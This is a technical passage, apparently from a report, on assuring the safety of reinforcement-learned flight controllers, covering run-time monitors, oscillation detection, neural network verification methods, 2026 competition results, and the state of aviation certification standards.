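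The delay before the alarm uses up much of the safety margin. On the hypothetical aircraft, a 6-degree oscillation would produce about 46% of limit load before the alarm, and a 12-degree oscillation about 83%, in addition to the load from steady flight. A longer window would let the detector distinguish frequencies more precisely, but the larger oscillation would exceed limit load before the detector reacted. Limiting how fast the control surface moves could protect against the largest oscillations, because the limit acts immediately.

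The threshold must depend on frequency, airspeed and fuel, like the allowable angles that Sachs and colleagues describe for faulty actuators. With a window of 0.4 seconds, the detector responds to oscillations within about 2.5 Hz of its target frequency, so it should use the lowest allowable angle in that range. Detecting slow oscillations of the whole aircraft requires a second detector with a window of several seconds.

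A detector cannot determine from the command alone whether the network is causing a vibration or damping one that turbulence started. An accelerometer on the wing would help establish which way the wing is moving. The command adds energy to the vibration if the elevator's effect pushes the wing in the direction it is already moving, and removes energy if it pushes the other way.

Finally, the alarm has to trigger a response that stops the oscillation. Switching to the backup should work if the backup has low gain at the oscillation frequency. The switch should be latched, because an unlatched detector would return control to the network as soon as the backup's smooth commands had filled the detector's window. The network could then restart the oscillation before the wing had stopped vibrating, causing repeated bursts.

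### Sensors, models and sound backups

A monitor that reads the same sensors as the network can make the same mistakes. If a faulty altimeter reads 100 metres too high, the network descends too far and the monitor permits it. Auto GCAS therefore checks that the systems supplying its data are working. Without such checks, a failed navigation system could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Designers can also add reasonableness tests, which reject values outside a plausible range, and checks for missing signals.

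Even small measurement errors matter when the backup manoeuvre is a turn. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the airspeed and φ the bank angle. At 150 metres a second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 1,320 metres. If the true airspeed is 10% higher than measured, the radius is 21% larger, and an aircraft that began its turn at the last moment would overshoot the geofence by about 280 metres.

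The prediction can also fail because the model leaves something out. Guardrails did not model changes in airspeed, and Singletary and colleagues report that the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. In one test the aircraft reached 75 degrees of bank. A level turn at that angle takes 3.9 g, and the wing can produce that much lift only at about twice the stalling speed or more. Below that speed the aircraft cannot make the predicted turn, so the calculated margin is wrong. The team proposes limits on angle of attack and pitch angle as a next step.

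The backup has to work from every state in which the monitor might switch to it, including the middle of an oscillation, with the actuators moving at full speed and the wing vibrating. A prediction that starts from a calm state does not test this. Engineers could trigger the backup at many moments of a simulated oscillation, as the NF-15B team did with hardovers, and check both the loads and the flight path during the recovery.

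Hobbs and colleagues describe run-time assurance as adding to confidence in the primary controller, not replacing it. Its great practical advantage is that developers can retrain the network without verifying the monitor and backup again, but this holds only while the monitor can detect the new network's faults. If retraining replaces a slow drift towards the altitude floor with a 5 Hz oscillation, an altitude filter that was adequate for the old network offers no protection against the new one.

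## Formal verification and approval for flight

A run-time monitor protects an aircraft only from the faults it can detect, so engineers also want to know before a flight which commands a network can give. Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every state in a chosen range, whereas a test or a falsification search checks one flight at a time. Existing proofs cover from a single command to several seconds of simulated flight. Aviation authorities are still deciding how much to rely on these proofs.

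### Limits on a single command

Take a tiny network with two inputs and one command u:

u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

ReLU passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Let x₁ be anywhere between 0 and 1, and x₂ anywhere between 0 and 0.5. Interval propagation carries these ranges through the network one operation at a time:

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 1.5, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between −0.5 and 1.
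2. ReLU leaves the first range as it is and cuts the second to between 0 and 1.
3. The smallest possible command is therefore 0 − 1 = −1, and the largest is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5.

The true range is only 0 to 1. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the command equals 2x₂, and otherwise it equals x₁ + x₂, which is less than 2x₂. The interval method overestimated the maximum because it combined a sum of 1.5 with a difference of 0. No input produces both, since the sum reaches 1.5 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.5, which makes the difference 0.5.

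The interval result is still sound, meaning the real command can never fall outside it. But if safety required u to stay above −0.5, this method could not confirm that u meets the requirement, even though it does. In a network with many layers, the interval's excess width usually grows from one layer to the next.

Linear bounds reduce the problem by keeping track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. For a difference z between −0.5 and 1, ReLU(z) always lies between the straight lines z and ⅔(z + 0.5). If we put these lines into the formula for u, much of x₁ cancels:

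x₁/3 + 5x₂/3 − 1/3 ≤ u ≤ 2x₂

This proves that u lies between −0.33 and 1. The table compares it with two other ways to tighten the result.

| Method | Proven range of u | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1.5 | One pass |
| Intervals, with x₁ cut into ten slices | −0.1 to 1.1 | Ten passes |
| Linear bounds | −0.33 to 1 | One longer pass |
| Separate cases for x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ | 0 to 1 | Two cases |

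The last method is exact, but the number of cases can double with every neuron whose input may be positive or negative. Twenty such neurons can give about a million cases. Slicing also becomes slow, since ten slices for each of 12 inputs make a trillion boxes. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, so computing exact answers for large networks is as impractical as computing the exact gain discussed earlier. Practical tools start with bounds that are quick to compute and split the inputs only where those bounds are too loose.

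Output bounds are most useful when they apply to a particular situation. In the worked hazard analysis, one requirement limited the load-factor command to 90% of what the wing can produce at the current airspeed. Between 1.5 and 1.6 times the stalling speed, the wing can produce at least 2.25 g, so engineers could try to prove that the network never commands more than 2 g in any state within that speed range. A clamp that varies with airspeed would enforce the same limit without a proof. A proof would also show that the clamp never has to act in that range, and a failed attempt may reveal a state in which the network needs more training.

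### What a gain bound proves

Engineers can also prove how fast the command can change. If L is a proven bound on the network's gain, then

|Δu| ≤ L |Δx|

where Δx is the change in the state and Δu the resulting change in the command. The product of the layers' stretching factors, described earlier, is such a bound. In the example above, each of the two layers has a factor of √2, so L = 2. The network actually reaches this value, because u = 2x₂ over most of the range. In larger networks, engineers can get a tighter figure than this product by bounding the slope separately in each region of the state space.

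The earlier pitch controller with a 0.1-second delay shows the limits of such a proof. Suppose a network replaces it, issues 100 commands a second, and has a proven gain bound of 20 per second. The nose can turn at no more than 12 degrees per second, so the pitch error changes by at most 0.12 degrees between commands. Each pitch-rate command therefore differs from the last by at most 2.4 degrees per second, which rules out sudden jumps.

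The bound on each step of the command does not rule out a limit cycle. With a gain of 20, this loop oscillates by 0.9 degrees either way, and the command swings from +12 to −12 degrees per second and back 2.5 times a second. Each swing in one direction takes ten steps of 2.4 degrees per second, so every step obeys the bound.

To rule out the oscillation, engineers have to combine the gain bound with a model of the aircraft. For a controller with a constant gain, the limit in this loop was 15.7 per second. A network's gain varies with the state, but a standard result for delay equations of this type shows that a bound below 15 per second is enough if the network also always commands the nose towards the target and commands nothing when the error is zero. Few aircraft are as simple as this one-variable loop. Emami and colleagues write that researchers often could not establish a solid mathematical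 basis for the stability of neural controllers designed without a model of the aircraft.

### Following the closed loop

Reachability analysis deals with the network and the aircraft together. It computes a set that contains every state the aircraft can reach from a given set of starting states:

1. Bound the network's command over all states in the current set.
2. Use the aircraft model to compute a set containing every state that those commands can lead to before the next command.
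3. Check whether this set, including the states passed through on the way, stays clear of every unsafe state.
4. Repeat from the new set.

If none of the sets includes an unsafe state before the end of the chosen period, the controller is safe for that period in the model. If a set does include one, the real aircraft might still be safe, because the computed sets are larger than the true ones.

The sets can grow very quickly. Suppose the pitch error starts within 1 degree either way, and every 0.1 seconds the controller commands a pitch rate, in degrees per second, of −5 times the error, which takes effect without delay. Each step halves the error, so after ten steps it is below 0.001 degrees. A crude analysis bounds the command at 5 degrees per second either way but does not account for the fact that a positive error always comes with a negative command. Its bound on the error therefore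 grows to 1.5 degrees after the first step and 58 degrees after ten.

Better tools track how the command depends on the state from one step to the next. Some describe the set of reachable states with Taylor models, which are polynomials in the starting state plus a small interval that bounds the approximation error. In the example, such a tool would compute the new error as half the old error, plus or minus a small amount, so the set would shrink as it should.

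Engineers can model gusts as an unknown disturbance that takes any value within a stated range at each moment. They can also extend a proof indefinitely if the set of possible states after two seconds fits entirely inside the starting set, because the same proof then applies to each following two-second period. A small limit cycle could still continue inside the set, but it would never leave the sets computed along the way.

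### Aircraft in the 2026 competition

Every year, developers of reachability tools run them on a shared collection of neural controllers. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools on 12 problems, all on the same hardware. The table shows the problems closest to aviation.

| Problem | State variables | Network | Period | Result and computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 12 | 12 inputs, 6 outputs | 2 s | Three tools found a violation, in 1.9 to 6.8 s |
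| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 neurons | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 3,466 s; JuliaReach could not decide |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 neurons | 3 s | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it in 3.2 to 7.2 s |
| Collision-avoidance advice | 3, plus the last advice given | 9 networks, each with 5 layers of 20 neurons | 10 s | Two of four starting conditions proved and two violated, each in under 0.4 s |

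The results table for the fourth tool, immrax, marks the rigid body problem as violated, but the accompanying text and plot present it as proved.

The airplane had to keep its three attitude angles and its sideways position between −1 and 1. JuliaReach found a starting state from which the sideways position left this range within 0.7 seconds. The model is much simpler than a real airplane. It sets mass, moments of inertia and gravity to one, and the network commands forces and moments directly, so the aircraft has no wing that could stall and no actuators that could lag.

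The quadrotor had to settle at an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and stay there. CROWN-Reach proved this by splitting the starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide. The collision-avoidance result assumes a single pilot reaction, in the middle of the permitted range. If the pilot always reacted in the worst way, CORA and CROWN-Reach could prove only one of the four starting conditions safe.

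None of the 12 problems used a network with more than about a thousand neurons, and the proved, violated and undecided problems were essentially the same as in 2025. One network trained with reinforcement learning had to limit a spacecraft's speed during docking, and both tools that attempted this problem failed to solve it. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure more to the speed limit's nonlinear formula than to the network.

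The way a network is trained can make it much easier to verify. Two networks learned to guide a robot around an obstacle, one by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other by a method that updates the network for a whole set of nearby states at once. The verification tool CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Another tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the second. Developers who want a proof should therefore plan for it before training.

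The result of a proof can also depend on the assumed timing of commands. Three of four tools proved that a pendulum controller met its requirement when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool assumed that the command changed continuously, and found that the same controller did not meet the requirement. A proof for an aircraft needs to use the actual command rate and delay.

### Why these proofs say little about oscillation and loads

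None of the 12 requirements limits structural load or the number of command reversals. The closest one limits the swing of a pole balanced on a cart. The pole's angle and rotation rate had to stay within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 seconds into the run. CORA could prove this only after it shrank each starting range to 40% of its original size.

The quadrotor's requirement also limits oscillation, but only in altitude. The network issues ten commands a second. If it alternated its thrust at every command, so that the load factor jumped between 0 and 2 g, the quadrotor would move only 1.2 centimetres above and below its average height, well within the permitted 6. A controller that behaved this way could therefore meet the requirement, although the proof does not show that this network does so.

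A load-factor limit would be easy to add. The load factor is already a state variable in the model used by Singletary and colleagues, so "N stays below 4 g" has the same form as the limits on altitude and position. A limit on wing vibration would be harder to add, since each structural mode adds at least two state variables. The network also has to issue commands often enough to represent the vibration. At 50 commands a second, a proof covering two seconds has 100 steps, compared with 20 in the airplane problem. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that frequent commands made the pole-balancing problem difficult, because each pass through the network adds error to the set.

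### How a proof becomes evidence for approval

Conventional aviation software standards assume that engineers can trace each requirement to specific lines of code and then test those lines. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, explain why this assumption fails for neural networks. Testers normally check whether they have exercised every part of a program. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing.

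Proofs can fill part of this gap. The FAA has told industry that it expects requirements for several properties of a trained network. One is sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and a certified gain bound is direct evidence of it. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can help assess a network's stability and robustness for several certification objectives.

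The proof has to cover the network that runs on the aircraft. Engineers often train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a smaller onboard computer, which may round numbers differently. EASA's guidance requires developers to show that the conversion does not degrade the network's behaviour. If they calculated a gain bound before the conversion, they would need to add an allowance for rounding or recalculate it.

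Proofs also have to be part of a larger argument that the aircraft is safe. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, a general method for making such arguments, to reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding, so an aircraft developer would still have to add requirements for loads, handling and actuator wear.

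### Civil rules and standards in late 2026

No civil aviation authority has finished a process for approving a network trained by reinforcement learning that has full control of a passenger aircraft. The main documents are guidance, proposals or drafts.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 | Assistance to people and cooperation with them |
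| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed on 10 November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI |
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 3 | Proposed on 3 June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published in 2024 | Principles, without detailed certification rules |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft | Networks trained offline by supervised learning |
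| ASTM F3269 | Published in 2017, revised in 2021 | Run-time assurance around complex functions |

Authorities require more effort when a failure would have worse consequences. Assurance level A applies to functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and level D to those whose failure has minor effects. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only for functions below levels A and B, and only if it was trained offline by supervised learning, in which developers give the network examples with the correct answers. Full control of an airliner's elevator would normally fall under level A.

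In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third concept paper, which widens the scope to include aircraft that operate without a person present. Comments closed on 12 August, but in a September overview for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still calls the paper a proposed issue. The concept papers are guidance, but EASA already applies the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product.

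The binding framework will take longer. NPA 2025-07 is a notice of proposed amendment, written in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second notice was to follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the rules of each aviation field. EASA's September overview does not list this second notice among recent publications.

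The FAA started with individual projects. Its best-documented case is a small network by Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company and the FAA agreed on the evidence required and recorded it in an issue paper, a document for questions that existing rules do not cover. The network only gives advice and is assigned design assurance level D, so the case sets little precedent for a network that moves an elevator. The FAA's roadmap also separates "learned" AI, whose parameters no longer change, from "learning" AI. It plans to approve the learned kind first, so a network that adapts in flight, like the one on NASA's NF-15B, would have to wait.

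The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, is meant to give both authorities a common method. The committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limits the first issue to supervised learning and to level C or below, and leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue. By then, the committee had received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives target dates of 31 December 2026 for the first issue and 30 June 2027 for a study of what reinforcement learning would require.

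A developer might try to satisfy the draft standard through supervised learning, by training a second network to copy the first one's commands. The competition's airplane controller was made this way. But the standard also calls for correct and complete training data, so the developer would still have to show that the copied commands were right.

ASTM F3269 covers run-time assurance for functions that are too hard to assure by conventional means, including learned controllers, however they were trained. Following the standard is not enough for approval, because an authority still has to accept it for the particular aircraft and operation.

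### Structural rules and military practice

Structural rules apply whether a person, a conventional autopilot or a neural network commands the control surfaces. The European specification for large aeroplanes, CS-25, requires manufacturers to account for flight control systems when they calculate loads, both in normal operation and after failures. It also requires that any oscillation caused by a system failure not harmfully deform the main structure.

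CS-25 requires the full safety factor of 1.5 for normal operation, but lets the factor for a failure depend on how probable the failure is. A network can oscillate when nothing has failed, so it is unclear which rule applies. If an authority treated the oscillation as normal operation, the manufacturer would have to strengthen the structure or prove that the oscillation cannot occur. If the authority treated it as a failure, the manufacturer would need a credible estimate of its probability, which a few dozen flights cannot provide.

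Military services approve their own aircraft and can accept more risk for a test. US military engineers tailor the criteria in the 2014 handbook MIL-HDBK-516C to each aircraft. In an interview with The Air Current, Gray called the AI agents on the X-62A "completely unproven robots", so the case for flying them depended on the safety trips and the safety pilot. This practice supports testing a network within known limits but offers less guidance for routine service, where an aircraft may have no safety pilot.

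### Certifying the network or its monitor

The case for certifying only the monitor starts with its small size. Engineers can write down the requirements for a limiter or a ground-avoidance monitor and can trace and test its code by established methods, without repeating the work after each retraining. Formal proofs are also easier for a simple backup manoeuvre than for a network. In a 2021 document, EASA accepted that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough and may then have to address the safety risk in other ways.

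Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a stricter position in both North America and Europe, where a network gets no reduction in its assurance level simply because it is part of a larger system. This does not quite rule out the monitor-only approach, because in conventional systems a safety assessment can assign a lower level to a part if an independent part protects against its failures. The disagreement is over whether a monitor around a learned controller is complete and independent enough to justify that reduction.

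For airliners, authorities expect catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one such command in a million. Together they meet the target. If nobody can show that the network gives fewer than one dangerous command an hour, the monitor may miss only one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about three billion dangerous commands without a miss.

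Multiplying the failure probabilities of the learned controller and its monitor assumes that the two fail independently, which is false if they share a faulty sensor. The result also leaves out hazards that the monitor's designers overlooked, such as wing vibration.

The strongest available proofs for certifying a learned flight controller cover only small networks, simple aircraft models and a few seconds of flight, and each retraining requires a new proof. A certified network could still encounter a failure or gust that its proof doesn't cover, so the aircraft would still need a monitor.

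The most practical approach with current tools is to certify the monitor and backup for altitude, airspeed and load factor, and to prove a gain bound for the network to guard against fast oscillations. The requirements for altitude, airspeed and load factor are clear, and these quantities change slowly enough for a monitor to react. Fast oscillations are harder to handle this way because a detector needs up to half a second and a filter adds lag. The gain bound would have to be low enough that the network, actuators and aircraft model together produce no growing vibration at any structural mode. Proving this is a narrower task than proving the whole flight safe, but no published aircraft result from the 2026 competition attempts it.
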